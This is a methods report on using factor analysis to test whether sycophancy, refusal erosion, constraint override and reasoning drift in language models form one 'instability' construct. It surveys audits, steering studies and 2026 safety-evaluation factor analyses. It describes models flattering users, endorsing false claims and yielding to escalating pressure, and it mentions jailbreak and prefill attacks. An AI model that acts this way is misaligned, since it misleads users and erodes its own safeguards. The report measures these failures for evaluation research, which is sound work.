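Suppose the four behaviours are unrelated across models, but one judge scores all of them, and a quarter of the variance in each score comes from the judge's reaction to the model's style. Every pair of scores will then correlate at 0.25. A single factor with four loadings of 0.5 would produce the same correlations, so the product rule holds. The analysis would find an "instability factor" that reflects only the judge's reaction to style, and collecting more data from the same judge would not reveal the mistake.

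Asking for several scores at once adds a second risk, the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality colours the ratings of others. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) is open to this effect. Eight variants of Google's Gemini models answered 350 prompts that invited flattery, agreement or help with something unethical. A judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, then rated 8,830 responses, using a single call per response to give separate scores from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, untruthfulness and complying when the model should have refused. Sycophancy correlated with untruthfulness at 0.40 and with compliance at 0.36, and untruthfulness correlated with compliance at 0.32. Keough takes this as a sign that the failures cluster, but acknowledges that the design can't separate a real link from a halo effect.

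The human check suggests that the correlation between sycophancy and compliance can depend heavily on who does the scoring. Five people scored 73 of the responses, and their scores for the two behaviours correlated at 0.71. The judge's scores for the same responses correlated at 0.07. Neither figure is a good estimate of the true correlation, because the 73 responses were ones on which the judge's repeated votes had disagreed, and the raters were the author, three members of his family and one other person.

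The audit has other weaknesses that matter for a factor analysis:

- The correlations run across responses, so they don't show whether the more sycophantic models are also the less truthful ones.
- On untruthfulness, 94% of responses had the lowest possible score, and a small minority therefore carries the correlation of 0.40.
- Two of the three test conditions added an instruction to check the user's claims. Such an instruction can reduce sycophancy and errors together, so pooling the conditions may create some of the correlation.
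- The judge was also one of the models under test, and it came out as the least sycophantic. The scoring software could switch to another judge when it ran out of quota, and it kept no record of which judge scored which response.
- The same prompts recur throughout. Keough estimates that the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones.

Keough later had three more AI judges score 1,200 of the responses, three times each. Differences between responses accounted for 67% of the variance in the votes. About half of the rest came from differences between judges, which repeated votes by one judge can't average out. Three votes from three different judges are therefore more reliable than three from the same judge. For a factor analysis, giving each behaviour its own judge is better still, as is scoring at least one version of each behaviour without a judge.

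### Sycophancy as people rate it

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* gives the most direct evidence on whether people see sycophancy as one quality. Its developers started with 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour, taken from dictionary definitions and earlier research, and tested them on three samples of 291, 291 and 295 people. Each participant read one conversation and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on every statement. Of the eight statements the developers kept, three measure uncritical agreement (such as supporting the user's viewpoint), three measure obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and two measure excitement about the conversation.

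The third sample tested this structure on new people and new conversations. Three correlated factors fitted much better than one, with correlations between them of 0.44 to 0.58. The general factor underlying all three accounted for 70% of the variance in total scores in the second sample and 61% in the third. However, participants in the second sample trusted a chatbot less when they found it more obsequious (−0.26) and more when they found it more excited (0.24), so a total score combines facets that relate to trust in opposite directions.

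Even this scale shows some method variance. The three-factor model fitted poorly on one index until the developers let two of the uncritical agreement items correlate beyond what the factor explained. The developers attributed this correlation to the items' similar meaning, but they are also the scale's only reverse-scored items.

A bigger problem for the general factor is that the chatbots in the second and third samples were instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. Agreement and flattery therefore rose and fell together by design. Across all conversations in the second sample, uncritical agreement and obsequiousness correlated at 0.61. If the two kinds of chatbot were equally common, the published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.22 among chatbots with the same instructions. In the third sample, the correlation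 falls from 0.49 to about 0.27. People may still perceive a general sycophancy, but much of the evidence for it comes from the instructions. The correlations are also across conversations, not models, as in Keough's audit.

The developers then had three AI models apply the scale to 838 conversations. The table shows how many points higher each kind of rater scored the chatbots instructed to be sycophantic.

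| Facet | People, second sample | People, third sample | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 | 1.19 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* presents this as a success, because the AI raters told the two kinds of chatbot apart on every facet. But people saw only a small difference in excitement, while the AI raters saw one almost as large as the difference in flattery. A halo effect is a plausible explanation, particularly as the prompt told the AI raters they were rating sycophancy. The AI raters also had an example for each point of the scale and saw many more conversations, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a tester would probably find sycophancy more unified using these AI raters than using human ones.

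### Different kinds of pressure

Agreement may also be more than one thing, since a model might resist one kind of pressure and give in to another. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking and Mitigate Psychological Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, using 16 models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. They kept the questions that a model first answered correctly, applied seven kinds of pressure, and counted how often each one changed the answer. They then correlated these rates across models, not across conversations.

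The 21 correlations range from 0.80 to −0.51. The highest is between ethical pressure (a warning of terrible consequences) and technological self-doubt (a claim that the image is degraded). The lowest is between authority (a direct order from a superior to pick another option) and what Guo and colleagues call mimicry (a gentle hint that another option looks more likely). Mimicry's six correlations with the other pressures average about zero, while the remaining 15 average 0.50. Most of these pressures may draw on a shared tendency to comply, while following a hint may reflect something else.

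The two prompts in the pair at 0.80 are also similar in method, because neither names an alternative answer. They therefore can't measure agreement with a user's claim. A prompt that orders the model to choose option D can measure it, provided the tester counts only changes to D.

Sixteen models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.50 to 0.93, and the interval for −0.51 runs from about −0.80 to −0.02. The −0.51 is also the most negative of the 21 correlations, so chance has probably exaggerated it. It also depends a good deal on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which changed 94% of its answers under orders and 6% under hints. Without that model, the correlation is about −0.34.

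The negative correlation is in more serious doubt because the published matrix matches the rates in the paper's first version, and the current version reprints it alongside revised rates. The revised rates still give a high correlation between ethical pressure and self-doubt, about 0.92, but the correlation between orders and hints changes from −0.51 to +0.45. Until Guo and colleagues reconcile the matrix with the revised rates, the −0.51 is not reliable evidence that sycophancy splits into opposing parts.

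### Separate directions inside a model

The evidence so far comes from what models write. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked instead at the internal activations of five open models: two versions of Qwen3, two of Llama 3, and GPT-OSS-20B. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text.

They studied three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement is repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise is extravagant praise of the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual statements. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model replies "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5", the reply counts as both praise and sycophantic agreement. To rule out ignorance, they tested agreement only on questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody offered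 an opinion.

For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the activations over responses that showed it, and subtracted the average over responses that did not:

w = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both in all layers. The other four models showed the same general pattern.

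Different directions could still be parts of one mechanism, so the next step was to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is producing its answer:

new activation = old activation + αw

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

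| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Praise and agreement look convincingly separate in the Qwen models but less so in Llama, where steering praise moved another behaviour by 7.9 points. Part of the separation may come from how the two were measured. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured agreement from the model's answer to a question, but measured praise by making the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two scores differ in both behaviour and method, and any overlap is hardest to see in that kind of comparison.

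The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker than the table suggests, because the models already agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones before steering. Adding a single direction for agreeing with anything would raise agreement only with false claims, since agreement with true claims had no room to rise. Subtracting it would lower agreement only with true claims. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered in these ways, so one general tendency to agree could have produced much of the same pattern.

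A harder set of questions, about common misconceptions, left more room for the rates to change. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time and correctly agreed with true claims 6.2% of the time. Steering sycophantic agreement up raised the first rate to 52.7%, and steering it down lowered it to 45.3%. The second rate moved by no more than 0.2 points. These changes are small, but floor and ceiling effects can't easily explain them.

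The results were mixed in a test with several turns of pressure. Steering sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering genuine agreement. But the two increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Reversals matter most here because they are close to what instability means, and on that measure the two directions are not clearly distinct.

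Vennemeyer and colleagues also acknowledge that they left out other behaviours that people call sycophantic, such as emotional validation and accepting a user's framing, had no realistic test of praise, and looked only for linear directions in one part of the network. They built their examples so that praise appeared equally often with true and false claims. That is a sensible way to isolate each behaviour, but it removes any natural tendency for praise and false agreement to occur together.

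### Separable parts can still vary together

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* does not rule out a sycophancy factor. Steering shows how changing one behaviour inside a single model affects another, whereas a factor analysis compares scores across models. Behaviours with separate mechanisms can still have correlated scores if something raises both.

Training is an obvious candidate for the common factor. Suppose some developers reward their models heavily for pleasing users and others hardly do, and that the reward encourages both praise and false agreement. The two scores will correlate across models. Now suppose someone subtracts the direction for praise from one of the heavily rewarded models. The model stops flattering but still agrees falsely, because the intervention doesn't undo training's effect on agreement. In the equation x = λf + e, the intervention has changed e for one indicator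 and left f unchanged. A one-factor model allows this, so selective steering doesn't count against it.

Conversely, a single mechanism could drive both praise and agreement without making them correlate across models, if it is equally strong in every model.

Earlier success in steering sycophancy with a single direction doesn't show that the behaviour has a single cause either. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction computed from mixed examples of praise and agreement will overlap with the direction for each, so it can shift both at once.

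The separate directions matter more to a developer, because they suggest that training a model not to flatter may leave it just as willing to endorse a false claim. For a factor analysis, it is safest to enter false agreement and praise as separate indicators, ideally measuring each with two methods. The tester can combine them if they correlate strongly across models even when the methods differ. Otherwise, an average would hide the difference between them, and its correlation with refusal erosion would depend on how the two were weighted.

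The other three behaviours need the same check. Camassa and Shiller use two kinds of instruction, to repeat a fixed phrase or to write a full response in a certain way, and these could serve as two measures of constraint override. For refusal erosion, a tester could compare requests for forged documents with requests for another person's private details. For reasoning drift, they could compare cases where the model loses a right answer with cases where it forgets a premise. If a behaviour's measures don't agree, each should go into the analysis as a separate indicator under its own name.

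## Running the factor analysis, with a worked example

Once the scores have passed their checks, the tester puts them all on scales where a higher number means more failures, then calculates the correlation between each pair of behaviours. Twenty-four models scored on four behaviours give 96 scores but only six correlations, and the factor analysis works from those six. Plotting each pair of scores first is worthwhile because a few outlying models can produce a high correlation by themselves.

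Two invented sets of correlations show how factor analysis distinguishes one factor from several. Matrix A comes from a single factor with the loadings used earlier: 0.8 for sycophancy, 0.7 for refusal erosion, 0.6 for constraint override and 0.5 for reasoning drift. In matrix B, the behaviours form two pairs, as they might if models had one weakness in handling pressure from the user and another in keeping track of information.

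| Pair of behaviours | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and refusal erosion | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Constraint override and reasoning drift | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy and constraint override | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Refusal erosion and reasoning drift | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy and reasoning drift | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Refusal erosion and constraint override | 0.42 | 0.20 |

All the correlations in both matrices are positive, a pattern called a positive manifold. Suppose for now that the figures are exact, as if the tester had measured an unlimited number of models.

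### The tetrad products

Rows one and two of the table split the four behaviours into two pairs, as do rows three and four, and rows five and six. Multiplying the two correlations in each split gives three tetrad products, which the one-factor model requires to be equal. In matrix A all three are 0.168. In matrix B they are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, so no set of four loadings can reproduce B's correlations.

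If sycophancy and refusal erosion share one factor, and constraint override and reasoning drift share another, only the two products made from correlations across the pairs have to match. Those two products match in B, so B fits two correlated factors.

A tester can do this check by hand for four indicators. Twelve indicators contain 495 sets of four, so testers instead use methods that summarise the whole matrix.

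### Why a large first component proves little

Principal component analysis is a common way to summarise the indicators. A principal component is a weighted sum of them, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component's weights give the sum the largest possible variance. Each later component has the largest variance possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A component's variance is its eigenvalue. Each standardised indicator has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of four indicators add up to 4.

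| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Share of variance in the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of matrix A | 2.27 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 57% |
| Eigenvalues of matrix B | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |

B's first component accounts for half of the variance, and all four behaviours load on it at 0.71. A tester who looked only at this component might report a general instability factor, although no single factor can produce B's correlations. The component is an average of the four scores, and an average of positively correlated scores always has a large variance.

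In *Factor Models*, Shalizi (2016) describes principal component analysis as pure algebra that finds the directions of greatest variance in any dataset. A factor model, by contrast, is a hypothesis about where the correlations come from, and it can be false. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that reading components as factors amounts to assuming that the remainder, e, is zero for every indicator, which forces all the noise in a test into the components.

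Principal component analysis and common factor analysis use different values on the diagonal of the correlation matrix. Principal component analysis leaves the 1s there, so the components are fitted to all of each indicator's variance. Common factor analysis replaces each 1 with the indicator's communality, which is the share of its variance that the common factors explain. With one factor, the communality is the loading squared, so A's communalities are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. The communalities aren't known beforehand, so the software starts with a guess, estimates the loadings, recalculates the communalities and repeats until the values barely change.

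With the correct communalities, A has one eigenvalue of 1.74 and three of zero, so it has one factor. B, with communalities of 0.6, has eigenvalues of 1.6, 0.8, zero and zero, so it has two. A's factor explains 44% of the total variance (1.74 out of 4), while its first component explains 57%.

Components inflate the loadings too. Matrix A's true loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, but its first component has loadings of 0.83, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.65. When all the indicators of a factor have the same loading, λ, a formula given by de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis*, shows the size of the effect:

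component loading = √(λ² + (1 − λ²) / k)

Here k is the number of indicators per factor. A true loading of 0.5 becomes 0.56 with twelve indicators, 0.66 with four and 0.79 with two. The two methods therefore give similar loadings when each factor has many indicators, but not when it has few.

Principal component analysis also distorts the results when loadings are unequal. de Winter and Dodou report an example with two factors that correlate at 0.5, each with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Principal component analysis gave loadings of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.71 and a correlation of 0.32, so weak indicators looked almost as good as strong ones and the two factors looked less related than they were. Testing whether instability is one construct requires accurate loadings and an accurate correlation between factors, which is a good reason to use common factor analysis.

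### Choosing the number of factors

An old rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should explain more variance than a single indicator does. The rule gives the right answer for both matrices, one factor for A and two for B. It fails with real scores because chance correlations push the first eigenvalue above 1 even when the indicators are unrelated.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the fixed cut-off with one that depends on the size of the table. The tester generates thousands of random tables with the same numbers of models and indicators but no real correlations, and calculates the eigenvalues of each. If the first eigenvalue of the real table exceeds the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues of the random tables, the tester keeps a factor. The tester then compares the second eigenvalues in the same way, and continues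 until a real eigenvalue falls short. Horn compared each eigenvalue with the random average instead, according to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017).

Another version shuffles each column of the real table separately, which breaks the links between indicators but keeps each indicator's spread of scores. It suits failure rates, which often bunch near 0% or 100%.

The cut-offs can be surprisingly high. With 37 behaviours and 24 models, Petrova and Burden had to set the first at 5.34. The share of variance should also be compared with random data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), the first component explained only 28.2% of the variance, but that is well above the 15.3% to 20.8% that random data gave.

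For four indicators and 24 models, a rough calculation puts the 95th percentile in random data at about 1.75 for the first eigenvalue and 1.3 for the second. Both matrices have first eigenvalues well above that cut-off. B's second eigenvalue is only 1.2, so parallel analysis would keep just one of its two factors. Horn's original rule would keep both, because it uses the average second eigenvalue in random data, which is about 1.1. The 95th-percentile cut-off for the second eigenvalue doesn't drop below 1.2 until the table has roughly 60 models.

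The problem arises partly because the eigenvalues must add up to 4. B's first eigenvalue is 2.0, so the other three add up to 2.0, whereas in random tables of this size they add up to about 2.5. A strong factor can hide a weaker one in this way, which is called shadowing. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) discusses shadowing and notes that parallel analysis detects a factor only above a certain strength, which is hard to define. This is the dangerous error when testing whether instability is one construct, because it favours the answer "one".

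Parallel analysis can also keep too many factors. In the older simulations that *Deterministic parallel analysis* reviews, it was consistently accurate, but about 65% of its mistakes were of this kind. Its accuracy depends heavily on the number of cases. *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) tested it on simulated data with missing values, under 36 conditions at each sample size. It found the correct number of factors at least 95% of the time in all 36 conditions with 1,000 cases, but in only 14 with 100 cases, and few studies of language models have even 100.

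Another approach is to fit one, two and three factors and compare how well each solution predicts data left out of the fitting. *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024) found that this slightly outperformed parallel analysis in simulations. A tester with few models to test might use both methods and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the number of factors can't be determined from the data.

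### Rotation

When there are two or more factors, many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. The analyst chooses among them by rotation, usually aiming for loadings that are either high or near zero. Matrix A has only one factor, so there is nothing to rotate. For matrix B, three common choices give different results.

| | Sycophancy and refusal erosion | Constraint override and reasoning drift | Correlation between factors |
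|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 0.63 on factor 1, 0.45 on factor 2 | 0.63 on factor 1, −0.45 on factor 2 | 0 |
| Varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated | 0.76 on factor 1, 0.13 on factor 2 | 0.13 on factor 1, 0.76 on factor 2 | 0 |
| Oblimin, which lets the factors correlate | 0.77 on factor 1, 0 on factor 2 | 0 on factor 1, 0.77 on factor 2 | 0.33 |

Without rotation, B seems to have a general factor plus a contrast between the pairs. Varimax gives two separate weaknesses with slight overlaps. Oblimin gives two clean factors and their correlation, which is the number a tester most wants to know. A correlation near 1 would mean that the factors are the same, and one near 0 that the pairs have nothing in common. Varimax sets this correlation to zero whatever the data, so it can't show how closely the factors are related.

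Preacher and MacCallum warn in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine* that poor decisions about the model, the number of factors and the rotation can drastically change what an analysis appears to show. With Matrix B, for example, keeping one principal component yields a "general factor" with loadings of 0.71, while keeping two factors and applying varimax yields two apparently independent traits.

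### Comparing the rival models

So far the analysis has been exploratory, with every indicator free to load on every factor. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the tester decides beforehand which indicators belong to which factor, fixes the other loadings at zero and checks how well the model reproduces the correlations.

The chi-squared value, χ², measures the misfit. It grows with the gap between the implied and observed correlations and with the number of language models. If the hypothesis is correct, χ² should on average equal the degrees of freedom, df, which is the number of correlations minus the number of quantities the factor model estimates. There are six correlations here. A model with one factor estimates four loadings, so its df is 2. A model with two correlated factors also estimates the correlation between them, so its df is 1.

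Two fit measures put χ² on a more readable scale. RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is the misfit per degree of freedom, with 0 as the best value:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

CFI, the comparative fit index, is the proportion by which the model reduces the misfit of a baseline in which no indicators correlate, with 1 as the best value:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

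N is the number of language models, and the zeros mark the baseline. If χ² is below df, χ² − df is set to zero. Kearns gives the usual conventions. A fit is acceptable if RMSEA is at most 0.10 and CFI is at least 0.90, and excellent if RMSEA is at most 0.06 and CFI is at least 0.95.

The table shows the results if 24 models happened to produce exactly the correlations in each matrix.

| Correlations | Hypothesis | df | χ² | RMSEA | CFI |
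|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix A | One factor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matrix B | One factor | 2 | 8.8 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Matrix B | Two correlated factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One factor fits B very badly. The best one-factor solution has loadings of about 0.76 for one pair and 0.33 for the other. This implies a correlation of 0.11 within the second pair, but the actual correlation is 0.60. Swapping the loadings between the pairs fits equally well. Adding a second factor requires one extra estimate and reduces χ² by 8.8. This justifies the second factor under both of the usual criteria, since the penalty per extra estimate is 2 for the Akaike criterion (AIC) and the natural logarithm of N, here about 3.2, for the Bayesian criterion (BIC).

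The conventional cut-offs are unreliable for a problem this small. Even when the one-factor hypothesis is true, a study of 24 models will produce an RMSEA above 0.10 about 29% of the time. So a poor RMSEA alone is weak evidence against one factor, and comparing the one-factor hypothesis with its rivals matters more.

Rejecting a single factor for B doesn't rule out a general factor. Suppose every behaviour loads at 0.45 on a general factor, and the two behaviours in each pair also load at 0.63 on a factor that only they share. Behaviours in different pairs then correlate at 0.45², or 0.20, and those in the same pair at 0.20 + 0.63², or 0.60. This reproduces B exactly, just as two correlated factors do. Twelve indicators, three for each behaviour, avoid this problem because they have 66 correlations, enough to reject any of the competing models if it fits badly.

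| Hypothesis for twelve indicators | Quantities to estimate | df |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 12 loadings | 54 |
| Four correlated factors | 12 loadings and 6 correlations | 48 |
| A general factor plus four specific ones | 24 loadings | 42 |
| Four unrelated factors | 12 loadings | 54 |

The general-plus-specific hypothesis has the most loadings to estimate, so with few models it will often fit best just because it is flexible. It is also the most likely to give impossible answers, such as a negative variance for an indicator's remainder. An impossible answer usually means that the data can't support the factor model, and the tester should report it as a failure instead of adjusting the factor model until the answer looks possible.

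### Sampling error with 24 models

Correlations estimated from real data have sampling error. With 24 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.26 to 0.81, and for a correlation of 0.20 from about −0.22 to 0.56. Matrix B is made up of these two values, and their intervals overlap between 0.26 and 0.56. A study of B could easily produce six middling correlations that look like a single factor, and a study of A could produce two apparent pairs.

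Testing all six correlations together works better than inspecting them one at a time. With roughly 26 independent models, the χ² test would reject one factor for data from B about 80% of the time. But B is an easy case because its pairs are distinct. If the correlations were 0.50 within pairs and 0.35 across them, reaching the same power would take about 126 models. This less distinct pattern seems at least as likely for instability, since general capability or a shared judge could raise all the correlations.

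Textbooks give conflicting minimum sample sizes for factor analysis. MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, list recommendations from 100 to 500 cases, and from 3 to 10 cases per indicator. They argue that no single minimum exists, because the number needed depends on the communalities and on how many indicators each factor has.

MacCallum and colleagues reason from the equation x = λf + e. Even if the remainders, e, are unrelated across all possible models, they will correlate by chance in any sample, and those correlations distort the loadings. When communalities are high, the remainders are small and their chance correlations distort the loadings less. In one study they describe, 48 people were enough to recover the structure of a 16-scale personality questionnaire, probably because its factors were strong and clear.

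Language model studies can't count on favourable conditions. According to research reviewed by Brooks et al. (2023), about 60 cases may be enough at best, when communalities are high and each factor has at least seven indicators, but the twelve-indicator design has only three per behaviour. In the simulations in *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, few indicators per factor, weak factors and highly correlated factors each reduced accuracy. In some conditions, nearly all of the 1,000 solutions assigned at least one indicator to the wrong factor.

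### Models from the same developer

The intervals above assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so their scores tend to be similar. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures this similarity as the share of the variance in a score that comes from differences between developers rather than differences between models from the same developer.

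Medical and educational researchers have the same problem with patients from one clinic or students in one class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the design effect, where m is the number of cases per group:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. Suppose 24 models come from nine developers, an average of 2.67 each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 0.6 × 1.67, or 2.0, so the 24 models provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. If the intraclass correlation were 1, all the models from a developer would have the same score and the effective sample size would be nine.

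An intraclass correlation of 0.6 is not pessimistic, because the overall alignment scores that Petrova and Burden publish for 24 models from nine developers imply a value of about 0.78. That value would reduce the effective number of models to about 10. Developers also contribute unequal numbers of models, so the cautious version of the correction uses the size of the largest group. With four models from one developer and an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the effective number is about nine.

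These figures may exaggerate the loss for a factor analysis, because the design effect applies to averages. For the correlation between two unrelated scores, the product of their intraclass correlations replaces ρ. If both are 0.6, the product is 0.36 and the effective number is about 15. The right figure depends on how much of the correlation in a study comes from differences between developers, so 12 is a reasonable working value.

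With 12 independent models, the interval for a correlation of 0.60 runs from 0.04 to 0.87, and the interval for 0.20 runs from −0.42 to 0.69. The one-factor model's χ² for matrix B falls from 8.8 to 4.2, which is no longer enough to reject it at the usual 5% level. Standard software reports 8.8 either way, because it treats every model as independent. Parallel analysis makes the same assumption. Shuffling a column scatters each developer's models, so the random tables lack the clustering in the real one and the cut-offs are too low.

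Developer names are also an imperfect guide to which models are related. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they changed each model's responses. The rankings for two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44, while the correlations for all other pairs, each from different developers, were close to zero. By contrast, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the two different models with the most similar errors were Google's Gemma and a large Qwen model from Alibaba. Their errors were more alike than those of the large Qwen model and a smaller one. Capable models may make similar mistakes whoever trained them. A tester should therefore estimate the intraclass correlation separately for each indicator and look for models that resemble each other across developers.

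### Getting more from the data

The most useful remedy is to test more models from more developers. A fifth model from the same developer adds little new information, while the first model from a new developer adds almost a full independent observation. Public leaderboards contain thousands of models, but many are slight variations on the same few. Kearns describes an analysis that started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones.

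A larger sample may not represent language models in general. Kearns points out that developers may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and that the population changes quickly as new models replace old ones. If developers hold back models that fail badly on any one behaviour, the released models will vary less and the correlations will usually be weaker. Pooling several generations of models can strengthen the correlations, because behaviours that have all improved over time will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. A tester can check for this by repeating the analysis on models from a single year.

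On a fixed budget, it is also better to measure three indicators per behaviour reliably than ten noisily. When indicators outnumber models, some of the eigenvalues must be zero whatever the data. With 37 indicators and 24 models, at least 14 are zero, and the usual method of confirmatory analysis can't run. Testing each model on more conversations makes every indicator more reliable, which raises its loading. An indicator that would load at 0.70 without noise loads at 0.49 when its reliability is 0.50, and at 0.66 when its reliability is 0.90.

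The tester can check how much a result depends on particular developers by resampling whole families of models. With nine developers, this means drawing nine at random with replacement, including all the models from each one drawn, refitting the factor model, and repeating this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives an interval that allows for the similarity within families. Nine developers are too few for a precise interval, so it also helps to refit the model with each developer left out in turn. If removing one developer's models changes the result from one factor to two, the data don't support a general conclusion.

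Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogBattery*, which tested 54 open models from 23 families on 13 cognitive tasks. Parallel analysis kept two factors, both for the individual models and for the family averages, and the second eigenvalue was 2.22, above the cut-off of 1.82 from random data. But the second factor was unstable when they resampled whole families 2,000 times. The similarity between its loadings and the original ones had a median of 0.94 but an interval from 0.42 to 0.99, where 1 means the same pattern. A second component also did not reliably improve predictions for families left out of the analysis.

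The number of factors also depended on the choice of scores. When Hou and colleagues replaced the 13 performance scores with 12 measures of specific effects, parallel analysis kept one factor instead of two. A tester who tries several sets of scores, cut-offs and rotations can usually find a combination that gives the expected answer, even without intending to mislead.

Writing the analysis plan before scoring the models keeps the results from influencing it. The plan should specify the models and indicators, the extraction method, the cut-off for parallel analysis, the rotation and the rival hypotheses. It should also specify the software, since programs can implement methods of the same name differently. Hou and colleagues label the choices they made after seeing results, so readers can discount the findings that depend on them.

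The plan should also include criteria for each conclusion. A tester might accept one factor only if it fits about as well as four correlated factors and the result holds when any one developer's models are removed. They might accept several factors only if the interval for at least one correlation between factors stays well below 1. If neither condition holds, the study is inconclusive, which is the most likely outcome with 24 models from nine developers unless the behaviours are as distinct as the pairs in matrix B.

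## What factor analyses of safety and alignment tests have found

Three studies from 2026 applied these methods to safety and alignment tests and found from one strong factor to three. None covers all four kinds of instability. Two of them, Petrova and Burden's study and OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, appear earlier in this report. The third and largest is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026).

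| | Petrova and Burden | *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Models | 24, from nine developers | 13, all from OpenAI | 134, from many developers |
| Tests | 37 behaviours | 33 evaluations | 8 benchmarks |
| Scoring | One AI judge | Varies by evaluation | Varies by benchmark |
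| Mean correlation | 0.540 | 0.107 | 0.10 |
| Variance explained by one component or factor | 60.2% (component) | 28.2% (component) | 47% (factor) |
| Factors kept | One | No number given | Three |

### One factor in 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden tested the models on 904 scenarios, many with several turns. In one, a user wants help polishing the pitch for a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user replies that Uber lost money for years too. If it objects again, the user says they raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (the exact failure the scenario tests for) to 5 (exemplary), using criteria written for that scenario.

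Of the 666 correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, far above the cut-off of 5.34, and the second component explained only 7.8% of the variance, so parallel analysis kept one factor. It could still have missed a smaller second factor because of shadowing, since the first eigenvalue left only 14.7 for all the others combined, compared with about 32 in random tables.

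No behaviour on the list matches a kind of instability exactly, but several come close.

| Behaviour | Nearest kind of instability | Loading on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | 0.885 |
| Boundary erosion (resisting a gradual escalation of improper requests) | Refusal erosion | 0.904 |
| Goal stability (keeping the same objectives under pressure) | Constraint override | 0.894 |
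| Instruction hierarchy (following the right instruction when two conflict) | Constraint override | 0.428 |
| Consistency (holding the same position across interactions) | Reasoning drift | 0.710 |

Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, has no entry of its own. The closest entries are general robustness to attack, which loads at 0.800, and resistance to prefill attacks, which loads at 0.493. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

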